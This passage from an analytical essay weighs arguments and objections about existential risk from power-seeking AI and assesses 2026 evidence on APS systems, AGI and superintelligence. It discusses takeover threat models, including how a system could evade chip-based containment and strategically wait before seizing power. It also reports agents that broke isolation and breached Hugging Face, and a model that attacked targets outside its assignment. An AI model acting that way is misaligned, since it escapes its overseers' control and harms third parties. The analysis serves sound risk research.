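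Carlsmith's 2021 argument also has a gap. His version of instrumental convergence supports power-seeking only in some physically possible circumstances, while his alignment premise is about the circumstances that deployed systems actually encounter. Carlsmith has since called his discussion of instrumental convergence one of the weakest parts of the report. He now thinks there is no very clean argument for expecting dangerous power-seeking when AI systems can't take over easily. Instead, he points to a list of difficulties in controlling their objectives, abilities and circumstances, which become more worrying as takeover gets easier.

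Carlsmith thinks something closer to the classic argument works for AI that could take over very easily in many different ways. Such a system wouldn't need a strong desire for power, because seizing it would be so easy. On this view, the inference from bad objectives to power-seeking is more secure in an argument that opens with superintelligence than in his own argument about APS systems. But even a superintelligence could have values that ruled out taking over, so its ability to do so isn't enough to answer Thorstad's objection.

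### Catastrophe without an AI agent

An AI system without goals of its own can still be dangerous if the people using it have dangerous goals. Suppose an intelligence agency has a system that is very good at hacking and manipulating public opinion but does nothing between instructions. The agency's staff choose the targets, decide when to hide, and work out how to respond to setbacks. If they used the system to take permanent control of the world, nearly everyone else would lose power, even though no AI had sought it. Stuxnet, the malicious program that sabotaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme, is a small precedent, because the people behind it did all the strategic planning.

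A catastrophe like this could also happen sooner than one that requires APS systems, if AI becomes good enough at hacking or weapons research before it can plan reliably by itself.

Carlsmith says his report examines only one kind of worry about AI. The risk of misuse therefore doesn't make his premises false, but his probability estimate doesn't include it. The reviewer Eli Lifland put the chance of the catastrophe Carlsmith describes at 30% and the chance of any existential catastrophe involving AI at about 35% to 40%. Misuse doesn't explain all of the difference, because Lifland also thought the premises missed some scenarios with misaligned systems.

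One reply is that the agency's staff and their AI together have all three APS properties. That is a reasonable description, but it matters whether the people or the AI do the planning. If people do it, governments can restrict access to powerful AI and investigate those who conspire to misuse it. The need for human direction also limits how many systems a small group can use at once. But making the AI more obedient would not protect against misuse by the people directing it.

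Carlsmith argues that people can more easily contain a system that doesn't seek power. This argument is persuasive for a malfunctioning electrical grid but less so for misuse, because the people in charge of the system can resist attempts to contain it.

An argument that opens with AGI can still leave out misuse. Beckstead's second step covers only loss of control, so it excludes a dictator whose AI does exactly as he wishes. An argument that opens with superintelligence can include misuse of a superintelligence if its later steps allow for it, but it leaves out a dictator who succeeds with a weaker AI tool.

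An argument that opens with transformative AI avoids the objection because the term's definition doesn't depend on the kind of system. If the next step is to estimate the probability of any existential catastrophe from such AI, the estimate covers a takeover by agents, a permanent dictatorship, and the slow-rolling catastrophe in the MTAIR model.

However, one probability then covers dangers with different causes and remedies. Better alignment would reduce the chance that AI agents take over, but might help a dictator by giving him more dependable tools. Restricting access could hinder the dictator but do little about a misaligned system that its developer deploys itself. To judge how much either measure would help, a forecaster has to split the total probability by cause, which means asking again whether the AI is an agent. Some futures would also be hard to classify. For example, a government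 might rush to use AI against its rivals and then lose control of it. Adding separate estimates for misuse and misalignment would count that future twice.

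## Which objections depend on how capable the system is?

An AI agent with harmful aims is dangerous only if it can pursue them when people resist. Four common objections concern this ability: that a system can outperform every individual without outperforming humanity, that superintelligence may come late or never, that ability isn't the same as power, and that the word "intelligence" changes meaning partway through the argument.

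### Outperforming individuals and outperforming humanity

Introductions to AI risk often say that humans dominate other species because they are more intelligent, so something more intelligent than humans would dominate them. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) replies that individual intelligence explains little of human power. She compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average American today. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the oceans. Bob benefits from knowledge and tools that other people built up over millennia, and from banks and communications that let him cooperate with strangers.

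Grace uses "superhuman" to mean somewhat more capable than the most capable human. She thinks such a system would speed up particular research projects but wouldn't match a whole society's research. For example, the Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even though the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann joined it.

She leaves open that AI systems could win. They can read much of what humanity has written down, and she guesses that they would coordinate better than people do. The outcome then depends on how much thinking they do in total. The word "superhuman" applies if all the world's AI systems together are slightly more capable than von Neumann, in which case they probably couldn't take over, and also if they are as capable as a million human civilisations, in which case they probably could.

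Grace also points out that people will have AI. An AI agent that made art would have been far faster than a human artist working in 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than one working in late 2022, who could use an image generator. She expects agents to keep an advantage in quick exchanges, where stopping to consult a tool takes too long. On large, slow tasks such as scientific projects, people with good tools might do about as well as agents.

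Leopold Aschenbrenner made a similar case in 2021 in his answers to *Alignment report reviewer questions*, the form that Open Philanthropy sent to Carlsmith's reviewers. He expected APS systems to appear in a world already full of other advanced AI, including specialised programs for defending computer networks. He also thought that competition from other powerful agents already restrains those whose aims differ from most people's, such as Amazon and the Chinese state. He gave the disempowerment premise 20%, where Carlsmith gave it 40%, and that change alone would halve Carlsmith's total to about 2.6%.

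Carlsmith replied that he wasn't assuming a single system would defeat everyone else. No single human has taken over the world, but chimpanzees are still at the mercy of humans as a group. He imagined several powerful systems, each trying to maximise clicks on a different website. They might keep one another in check, but people could no longer compete with any of them. So rivalry between AI systems protects people only if people can still compete using the tools they control.

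Carlsmith described two ways people might compete with APS systems that seek power in unintended ways. They could use APS systems of their own that don't seek power in this way, or rely on other advantages, such as simpler tools, control of computer chips and existing armies. He thought those other advantages would help only temporarily, at best, if the leading systems kept improving.

Aschenbrenner doubted that so many different systems would all go wrong in the same way. Carlsmith answered that they could for the same reason, because if nobody knows how to align APS systems, everyone who builds one will build a misaligned one. This answer works well for APS systems but less well for specialised tools, since a network-defence program that doesn't plan won't plan to seize power. Carlsmith accepted that his case assumes planners will outperform such tools at tasks that bring power. If they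 don't, he said, that would be a big source of comfort, and it would also weaken his incentives premise.

Grace adds that the usual argument seems to apply equally well to corporations, which pursue goals, exceed any individual's abilities and don't fully share human values. Yet few people expect corporations to end humanity. Someone who thinks AI is different has to say why, and that reason becomes part of the argument. One reason, which Carlsmith gives in a footnote, is that corporations consist of people, so human abilities limit them and human values guide them in ways that wouldn't apply to an organisation made up entirely of machines.

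This first objection is most serious for arguments that open with APS systems or AGI, since a system can qualify as either without matching a large organisation. The objection is weaker if AGI is defined as Beckstead defines it, with AI already running most companies, because people would then have much less of the economy to use in competing with AI.

An argument that opens with superintelligence avoids most of the objection if the definition compares the system with whole organisations. But Grace's point about tools can still apply. The Google DeepMind definition compares the system with tens of thousands of experts using the technology of 2010. A system could beat that group and still lose to the people of its own time, who would have much better AI.

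### Superintelligence may come late or never

The philosopher David Thorstad accepts, for the sake of argument, that AI may approach human intelligence, but disputes the claim that it would then quickly become far more intelligent than people. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad 2024), he describes the hypothesis as the claim that the general intelligence of self-improving AI will grow at an accelerating rate until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people and control humanity's fate.

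Thorstad begins with how much growth this requires. Even if intelligence doubled every two years, a thousandfold increase would take 20 years. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Thorstad thinks a claim like that starts out improbable and so needs strong evidence. A period of fast growth isn't enough evidence, because fast growth often stops. A 1960 paper extrapolated world population growth and predicted an infinite population by 2026.

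He then gives reasons to expect AI's growth to slow down too.

- **Ideas get harder to find.** American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. Computer chips kept improving from 1971 to 2014, but only because companies spent enough to offset an eighteenfold fall in research productivity. An AI researcher would face the same shortage of easy discoveries.
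- **One slow part can hold back the whole.** If engineers speed up nine-tenths of a program's running time without limit and can't speed up the rest, the program becomes at most ten times faster. Factories, mines and power stations can similarly delay better hardware.
- **Physical limits apply.** When Thorstad wrote, the smallest transistors were only about ten times as wide as an atom, and a new chip factory cost billions of dollars.
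- **Performance lags behind computing power.** In chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and the modelling of oil reserves, exponential increases in computing power have produced only linear gains. The number of transistors on the best chips grew about 33 million times between 1972 and 2022, and few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

None of this makes rapid growth impossible, so Thorstad also examines the arguments for it. Chalmers supported his proportionality thesis by arguing that Alan Turing was only somewhat better at design than an average person, yet he designed a computer while the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single case from the earliest days of computing, when easy discoveries were plentiful, so it is weak evidence about the thousandth round of improvement. He adds that Chalmers confuses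 intelligence with skill at designing machines, since some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than him but still unable to design a computer.

Bostrom gave more detailed reasons. For example, he suggested that engineers who could run a copy of a human brain on a computer could quickly improve it by simplifying it, and that an AI could learn a great deal from a larger library. Thorstad finds such improvements plausible but thinks Bostrom draws too strong a conclusion from them. They would give AI a boost, but Bostrom himself expected the gains from copied brains to diminish soon.

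Like Thorstad, Bales and colleagues want more evidence, but they think the proportionality thesis is less outlandish than it sounds. A 10% gain in intelligence could lead to a 10% gain in design ability indirectly, by giving human engineers ideas for a different system, and the process could take years of trial and error. This makes the thesis easier to believe but less useful to anyone who expects superintelligence within months of human-level AI.

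They also raise a problem of measurement. Perhaps we can rank systems by intelligence but can't say that one is twice as intelligent as another. In that case the proportionality thesis has no clear meaning, and neither does the claim that intelligence grows more slowly than computing power. In chess, how fast a program seems to improve depends on the scale. A lead of 400 Elo points means the stronger player should score about ten points for every one the weaker player scores. A program that gains 400 points every decade improves linearly in Elo, but its odds against an opponent who doesn't improve grow tenfold each decade.

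Thorstad's evidence about hardware also covers only part of recent progress, since Google DeepMind's researchers attribute most of the growth in effective computation to higher spending and better algorithms. Spending and algorithmic progress could reach limits too, but it is unclear when from the earlier estimates of how much AI speeds up AI research.

Thorstad's case matters most for an argument that opens with superintelligence and has a deadline, because it lowers the probability of the first step. It doesn't affect the conditional claim in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which takes the arrival of superintelligence as given. In an argument that opens with AGI, it lowers the probability of getting from AGI to superintelligence.

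Slower progress would leave Carlsmith's argument mostly intact, since an APS system only has to beat the best humans at some tasks. Thorstad gave APS systems a 75% chance by 2070 when he reviewed that argument. But slower progress would still weaken the disempowerment premise. Carlsmith called people's other advantages a temporary fix because he expected the leading systems to keep improving, and the fix would last longer if they improved more slowly.

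### Ability isn't power

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think superintelligence is the wrong concept to reason with. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that power, meaning the ability to change one's environment, is what matters for safety. People have gained that ability through technology rather than better brains, and AI is one more technology that can add to it. They therefore want to stop AI's abilities from turning into power, for example by restricting what a system can access and monitoring what it does.

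Grace had earlier collected evidence that greater ability often doesn't bring greater power. Elephants are smarter than gnats but don't rule them. People with an IQ of 130 earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ. Money, allies, legal rights and a reputation for honesty also bring power, and an AI system might have none of them. If it can't own property and its wages go to its owner, its work makes only the owner richer. She adds that people may prefer a less capable arrangement they understand to a more capable system they can't trust.

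Some of this evidence is weak. Elephants can't make plans about gnats, and the people in the income comparison differ much less from one another than a superintelligence would from them. Grace anticipates the second reply. She doesn't think humans are nearly identical in ability, because in chess the gap between the best and worst human players is about 2,000 Elo points, a large part of the whole range. But software, unlike a gifted human, can make a million copies of itself. Bales and colleagues treat sheer numbers as a separate route to power, which cooperating AI systems could take without being superintelligent.

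Four years before Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, Carlsmith responded to a proposal much like theirs. Aschenbrenner had suggested controlling dangerous AI by controlling its computing power, if necessary by sending the navy to intercept chip shipments and firing missiles at data centres. Carlsmith agreed that physical control of chips would help, but he listed ways it could fail. A system might hack into computers, buy time on them, or persuade or threaten people into helping it. The dangerous work might be happening inside a government. Officials might not be sure that anything was wrong, or might decide that the drawbacks of intervening were too great. Running a trained system also takes much less computation than training it, so a system might not need a large share of the world's chips to pose a serious threat.

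His second answer doesn't require deception. Suppose chimpanzees became superintelligent and would do extremely useful work in return for food and entertainment. Some people would employ them even knowing that they wanted more power, and the chimpanzees might end up with a lot of it. Restrictions on access work only if the people who profit from a system keep enforcing them.

I. J. Good's ultraintelligent machine could surpass people at every intellectual activity, but some activities leave little room to do better than people. Grace calls this room "headroom". Nobody can beat a careful player at noughts and crosses, and chaotic weather may limit every forecaster. She guesses that there is a lot of headroom overall. A small advantage can be enough to win a contest, and low headroom in most fields wouldn't protect people if there were plenty in hacking or military strategy. Low headroom in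 most fields is also a bigger problem for a definition that requires great superiority in virtually every domain than for Carlsmith's, which requires superiority in only some.

The definition of an APS system answers part of the objection because it already refers to tasks that bring significant power in today's world. But a system can be the best strategist in the world and still have nobody to command. If the argument starts with AI that already does nearly all jobs, people have granted much of the access before the second step begins. If it starts with superintelligence, the objection applies to the step from thinking better than people to controlling them.

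### Two senses of "intelligence"

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021), the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argue that the standard case for AI risk uses "intelligence" in two senses. The case can be set out like this:

1. AI could become superintelligent, and people would then lose control of it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal.
3. So AI could escape human control while pursuing a goal that is disastrous for people.

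The second premise is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. As Bales and colleagues explain, Bostrom's argument for it treats intelligence as instrumental, meaning skill at finding the best way to reach a given goal. Müller and Cannon accept that the thesis might be true of intelligence in this sense. But they think a machine could threaten humanity only if it had general intelligence, which includes the ability to reflect on its goals and change them. They argue that such a machine would look for rational and ethical coherence, so it might not keep a disastrous goal. If they are right, the two premises are plausible only if "intelligence" means something different in each, so the conclusion doesn't follow.

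One way to test this is to take "intelligence" to mean instrumental skill in both premises. The second premise is then as plausible as before, and the question is whether a machine could defeat people without being able to question its final goal. It would need to predict what people will do, notice when a plan is failing and choose a better one. None of that obviously requires the ability to question the goal, just as a general can revise every part of a campaign without asking whether the war is just.

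Now suppose "intelligence" means general intelligence throughout. A machine that reflects on its goals needs some standard to judge them by. If its only goal is to get clicks on a website, reflection might make it pursue clicks more consistently. Müller and Cannon must also assume that sufficiently reflective minds tend to arrive at decent values whatever they start with. Bales and colleagues doubt this because many people in history could reflect on their aims and still threatened large parts of humanity.

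Aschenbrenner's view of values was similar to Müller and Cannon's. He argued that evolution, though crude, produced creatures with a sophisticated morality, so training might do the same for AI, and that a more intelligent AI might understand better than people what is right. This was one of his two reasons for giving Carlsmith's last premise a probability of 50% instead of 95%. Carlsmith asked whether he really expected a system trained to maximise clicks to end up with something like human morality.

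The charge of equivocation therefore fails against an author who says which skills the argument needs. Carlsmith does this by replacing "intelligence" with a list of tasks and two features of planning. Bales and colleagues likewise suggest that "supercapability" is a better word than "superintelligence".

Bostrom's definition is more open to the objection, because "virtually all domains of interest" may include moral reasoning. A superintelligence would then by definition be better than people at working out what is right. It still might not care, just as an expert on tax law can cheat on his taxes. So the objection is still a reason to give the alignment step a lower probability. How much lower depends on how closely the reader thinks moral understanding and moral motivation are linked.

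### The missing premise

An author can make the same kind of mistake with the system that opens the argument. It is easier to show that a weak system will arrive, and easier to show that a strong one would be dangerous. If the author argues that a weak system will arrive and then that a strong one would be dangerous, both premises are plausible, but they are about different systems and so don't show that a dangerous system will arrive.

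The forecaster with 100 futures shows how this can distort a risk estimate. She gives human-level AI an 80% chance, and catastrophe a 20% chance if people build superintelligence. Multiplying the two gives 16%, but her own total is 10%, because people build superintelligence in half of the futures with human-level AI, and the other half are much safer.

To avoid this, an argument needs a bridging premise about how the system in the first step leads to the danger in the later ones. The weak system might improve, or help people build a stronger one. Many weak systems might together have the abilities of a strong one, or they might gain money and influence over decades without becoming much more intelligent.

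Thorstad's case is about the first of these routes. Aschenbrenner's case is mostly about the second and third, because he thinks rival AI systems would restrain one another and people would notice a gradual loss of control. Critics can examine a more specific claim when an author names the route.

The table shows the step whose probability falls if each objection is right.

| Objection | APS system | AGI or HLMI | Transformative AI | Superintelligence |
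|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beating individuals isn't beating humanity | Disempowerment | The bridging premise or disempowerment | The step about takeover, if there is one | The first step if the definition refers to organisations, otherwise disempowerment |
| Superintelligence may come late or never | Disempowerment, slightly | The bridging premise | The first step, if the author expects superintelligence to cause the change | The first step |
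| Ability isn't power | Disempowerment | Disempowerment, less so if AI already does most jobs | The first step, if the change depends on people giving AI access | The step from ability to control |
| "Intelligence" has two senses | Alignment, only if better reasoning improves values | Alignment | Alignment, if a later step includes it | Alignment |

An APS argument can need a bridging premise too. Before introducing his six premises, Carlsmith describes a general picture in which building agents much more intelligent than humans is playing with fire. He concedes in a footnote that this picture may require AI to automate more of human thinking than his advanced-capability condition does. So even if the general picture is persuasive, it doesn't fully support the same concern about a system that is superhuman only at hacking. In the six-premise argument, the disempowerment premise has to supply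 the missing support.

### Warning shots

A warning shot is an early failure that alarms people but leaves them able to recover. For a misaligned system to cause one, it must be strong enough to do serious harm and too weak to take permanent control. How long AI spends between those two levels depends on the distance between them and on the speed of progress:

$$\text{years of warning} = \frac{T - D}{g - h}$$

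Suppose, on an invented scale, that AI can do serious damage at level 60 and that, when it first reaches that level, it would need to reach 100 to be able to take over. If AI gains 10 points a year and defences don't improve, people have four years between the first systems that can do serious damage and the first that could take over. If better defences raise the takeover level by 6 points a year, people have ten years. If defences raise it as fast as AI improves, AI never reaches it.

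In these terms, Grace's point about tools is a reason to expect a larger h, Thorstad's case is a reason to expect a smaller g, and the claim that ability isn't power is a reason to think T is high.

Aschenbrenner described how a warning might save people. A system does something frightening, people shut it down, and governments suspend work on similar systems while researchers use safer AI to solve the alignment problem. He expected governments to act because he thought they were, if anything, too cautious about new technology. For example, American regulators paused a Covid-19 vaccine during the pandemic over extremely rare side effects. Carlsmith agreed that people are often cautious but gave gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous in order to study them, as a counterexample.

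Carlsmith also thought Aschenbrenner's story needed a system strong enough to frighten governments into jointly halting a very profitable industry but too weak to take over, and he suspected that this was "a narrow band". In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares is more pessimistic. He thinks the band is narrow for any failure that does enormous damage but leaves people able to recover, and he doubts that people would respond well to a warning if they got one.

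The credences for Carlsmith's fifth premise give a rough measure of this disagreement. Subtracting them from 100% gives the chance that people keep or regain control after a trillion dollars of damage, which is 60% for Carlsmith, 80% for Aschenbrenner and 95% for Good Judgment's superforecasters. Soares used the short version of the argument, which combines several steps. He gave a 95% chance of catastrophe if the systems arrive and prove hard to make safe, which leaves 5% for every way of avoiding it, including recovery after a warning. Part of the gap between him and the others comes from the kind of system that opens the argument. He had his much more capable "Scary systems" in mind, and a failure can't serve as a warning if the machine can kill everyone at once.

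AI may also pass through the band without causing a warning shot. A system with strategic awareness can often tell that an attempt to seize power would fail, which gives it a reason to wait. Systems that misjudge their chances or care only about the near future are the most likely to give people a warning. And people may not correct the failures they do see. Carlsmith imagines an AI that copies itself onto the internet and starts making money in secret. He thinks this might become one more problem the world has to live with.

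Most warning shots come after the first step of an argument that opens with APS systems, so the later premises have to account for them. If the argument opens with superintelligence, most of them come before the first step and can't appear as a later chance to recover. Someone who expects warning shots to work then has to lower the probability that people build superintelligence at all, or that it is misaligned if they do.

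## Have any of these systems been built by now, and what does that do to the arguments?

By the end of November 2026, senior people in the AI industry had announced that AGI exists, and one had announced superintelligence. Both claims have weaker evidence than the one that matters for Carlsmith's argument, which is that people can now build APS systems.

His first premise requires only that such systems be possible and affordable. If a current frontier model qualifies, its price is no obstacle. Anthropic charges $8 per million tokens (fragments of words) of input to its Claude Fable 5.2 model and $40 per million tokens of output.

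### Skill at tasks that bring power

Persuasion is the closest match to Carlsmith's capability condition, because researchers have compared AI directly with very good humans. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a June 2026 preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues, reports that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Winning over strangers is easier than holding a political coalition together, but an APS system needs to excel at only some of the tasks that bring power.

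The evidence on hacking is also strong, although it involves less direct comparison with people. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the "Critical" level of cyber capability, about seven months after it first treated a model as "High". That rating is the company's judgement of danger, not a result from a contest against the best human hackers. OpenAI has since limited another model, GPT-6 Cyber, to approved security customers. In testing, GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. This is impressive because Firefox's code is public and people have searched it for flaws for two decades, but the figure doesn't show what a first-rate human team would have found with the same time and budget.

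Scientific research is harder to judge. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published what he says is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. He credits the company's model Claude with the crucial steps. The proof is in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Eisenstadt and Metz report in *Anthropic researcher claims AI helped solve 150-year-old Riemann hypothesis* that Andrew Sutherland of MIT ran the check himself and had seen at least three others.

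That doesn't quite settle the matter. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* explains that Lean can confirm that an argument proves the statement at the top of the file, but people have to confirm that the statement is the Riemann hypothesis. The work wasn't fully automatic either. Alpöge started from a 1969 proof of a similar result and replaced a technique that fails with whole numbers, and Claude worked out how to complete the argument.

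Carlsmith required the system to do its tasks with almost no human help. In a recent test by METR, models had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff found none of them useful. So a model can contribute to a famous proof and still judge poorly which research is worth doing. Models seem to meet the capability condition for persuasion and probably for hacking, but not yet for research as a whole.

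### Planning

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of how long a task AI can handle. A model's time horizon is how long skilled humans take on tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

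METR updated the measure in November with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, describes continued exponential improvement in some abilities and weaker results on tasks that need judgement. Developers can train a model on millions of programming problems because a computer can mark the answers. Training a model to choose a research direction is harder because success may be difficult to define and may take years to confirm. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

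A long time horizon also doesn't prove that a model plans, because the horizon measures how long tasks take people. A model might finish a long programming task by reacting to one error message after another.

Some demonstrations are hard to explain that way. Anthropic says one of its engineers asked Fable 5.2 to design a prototype operating system, starting from an empty folder. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, the model coordinated more than 1,000 subordinate agents for eight days as they wrote, tested and reviewed code, and the result runs on a laptop. This is the company's own account of a single experiment. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* describes a similar but smaller test by an outsider, Ethan Mollick, who told the model to start a business that would earn him $20,000 in a year for 20 minutes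 of his time a month. It considered 22 ideas, chose a newsletter for people who sell equipment to parks and water projects, and read public agendas from 201 local governments to produce the first issues. This does not show whether the business will make any money.

Planning now seems the least doubtful of the three APS properties. By Carlsmith's standard, a system plans if an observer can predict its behaviour by assuming that it picks actions for their expected results. In the operating-system project, assuming that the model was trying to finish an operating system would help an observer predict its next step. Garfinkel's stricter notion of planning required a search that gets better when it runs for longer. Current models come close to that too, since they often give better answers when developers let them reason for longer.

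### Strategic awareness

Carlsmith's test for strategic awareness requires a system to understand what power would bring it and to use that understanding when it plans. The first part is easy to meet, since ordinary chatbots can discuss what an AI might gain from more computing power. Showing that a system meets the second part requires evidence of what it does when power would help it.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another were exchanging messages without permission, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to work out how the evaluation would score them. They had gained access to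 a real company's systems because it would help with their task, as instrumental convergence predicts.

The UK AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. In 29.2% of runs, the model completed a simulated attack that nobody had asked for, on targets outside its assignment, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The Next Web reported the result in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026). Anthropic has disclosed that its models breached three real organisations during evaluations that had been set up wrongly. These breaches are weaker evidence, because a model that mistakes a real company for part of an exercise has misunderstood its situation.

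These cases show systems recognising that extra access would be useful and planning to get it, but not a broad understanding of what lasting power over people would bring. An agent can work out that a password will help it finish a task without considering what would happen if it controlled a company or a government. The cases also don't show long-term goals, although Carlsmith's 2021 definition doesn't require them.

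He deliberately set a low bar in that definition, and a reader who applies it as written can reasonably conclude that APS systems exist. A stricter reader can still object that the awareness these systems show is too local, or that people do too much of the work in the tasks where AI excels. The case that current systems meet Hadshar's preconditions is weaker, because those require a system to pursue goals consistently over long periods.

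### The dispute over AGI

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, said "AGI has arrived". Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said he personally agreed. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition or a test, and that no test of AGI is generally accepted.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It tests ten abilities taken from a leading theory of human intelligence, such as mathematics, working memory, visual processing and speed. Each ability is worth 10% of the total, and a score of 100% means AGI. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%.

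The total score matters less than how it is spread across abilities. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but both it and GPT-4 scored zero for storing new long-term memories. Because each ability has equal weight, a system could score 90% and still be unable to retain anything it learned on the job. The paper has no scores for models later than GPT-5, so it can't settle the argument about Astra.

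Hendrycks and his co-authors emphasise that they are measuring human-level AI, not "economy-level" AI, and that a score doesn't directly predict automation. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* adds that their definition leaves out autonomous agency and leaves unclear whether performing when prompted is enough. A system could therefore be AGI in this sense without replacing any workers or having goals.

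The most striking evidence that Astra is AGI came from ARC Prize, which runs a series of puzzle tests for AI. Its ARC-AGI-3 benchmark puts a system in unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions, so it must work out both the goal and how to reach it. Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard software and 99.9% with software that preserved the model's reasoning from one request to the next. On 96% of levels, it needed fewer actions than the median human. ARC Prize nevertheless declined to call Astra AGI, and says that even a perfect score wouldn't prove that a system is AGI. The benchmark is meant to measure how efficiently a system acquires new skills, which is only one part of most definitions of AGI.

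Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and one of Hendrycks's co-authors, rejected Huang's claim. He cited a list of ten very different tasks that he had drawn up with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. They would regard success at eight or more as strong evidence that a system's intelligence is general. The case that Astra is AGI is weakest on generality, because much of the evidence comes from mathematics, programming and puzzles. AGI Society raises the related problem that adding up the achievements of several systems makes any one of them look more general than it is. For example, OpenAI has proposed a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous problem about fluid flow, but a more capable internal model produced it, and Astra helped to check it.

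Whether that last objection applies depends on the argument. A collection of programs can meet both Beckstead's definition of AGI and Carlsmith's definition of an APS system, so under those definitions the achievements of several systems can count together.

Mollick defines AGI as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people do on a computer. He calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, or "jagged AGI", because it still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks. He also notes that his definition excludes most jobs, in which using a computer is one task among several.

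The definitions funders and forecasters used are much harder to meet, because HLMI covers every task and Beckstead's AGI covers practically every job. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. One employer's work is a small sample, but one ordinary office job that AI can't do is enough to show that HLMI hasn't arrived.

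### Economic effects so far

Transformative AI is defined by its effects on society, and those measured so far are far smaller than the effects of an industrial revolution. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (August 2026) found that employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. That is a large effect on one group, but the title of their update begins *No Widespread Displacement*.

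In software, the field where AI is strongest, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases of finished software by only 30%, and that downloads didn't rise to match (described in MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity*, September 2026). Most of the gain seems to be lost after the coding stage, perhaps in testing or deciding what to build. McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2026* likewise found that only 37% of firms said AI had any effect on their operating profit.

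METR mentions two economic standards proposed for AGI, $100 billion in profits and economic growth of 10% a year. World growth has been closer to 3% in recent years, and none of these studies suggests that it is about to triple. The change AI has made to programming may meet Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's lowest level of transformative AI, an irreversible change to one important area of life. AI clearly hasn't reached their highest level, the one Karnofsky had in mind.

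We cannot yet rule out that transformative AI has already arrived by one of Karnofsky's three routes. AI could already have done the scientific work behind a technology that people will later credit with a new industrial revolution. Historians could then date transformative AI to 2026, even though nobody could have confirmed it at the time.

### A claim of superintelligence

On 22 November, Elon Musk, whose companies develop AI, replied to a post on X about the Riemann hypothesis by writing that undeniable superintelligence had arrived. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) notes that he didn't identify the model he meant or present specific evidence.

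Musk gave no reason to believe his claim. The AI researcher Yann LeCun answered that there are still no cars that can drive themselves in all conditions, while most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours of practice. This is a good objection if the definition covers everything people do, but a weaker one if it covers only cognitive tasks. Hong's results and METR's tests of judgement are better evidence against the claim, because they concern the kind of work that should be easiest for computers. A system that falls short of an ordinary employee can't greatly exceed humans in virtually all domains. Even if the proof holds up, it shows extraordinary ability in only one field, and a human mathematician was involved.

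### Granting the first premise

Suppose a reader decides that APS systems are now feasible, and changes Carlsmith's first credence from 65% to 100%. If the reader leaves his other 2021 figures alone, the total rises from about 5.1% to about 7.9%:

$$1 \times 0.80 \times 0.40 \times 0.65 \times 0.40 \times 0.95 \approx 0.079$$

The change is modest because he already thought APS systems were more likely than not. The total is still below his May 2022 estimate of more than 10%, which he gave before any of this evidence existed.

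The same step would raise some of his reviewers' totals much more. David Wallace's, for example, would rise from 2% to 20%, because he gave APS systems only a 10% chance. But he expected these systems to come late because he suspected that people would first have to understand an AI's goals. If developers have built them without that understanding, he would also lose his reason for optimism about alignment, and 20% may be too low for someone with his views.

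The same problem affects Carlsmith's figures. His later credences assume that APS systems become feasible at some point before 2070, not that they arrive in 2026. The 7.9% is an average over possible arrival dates:

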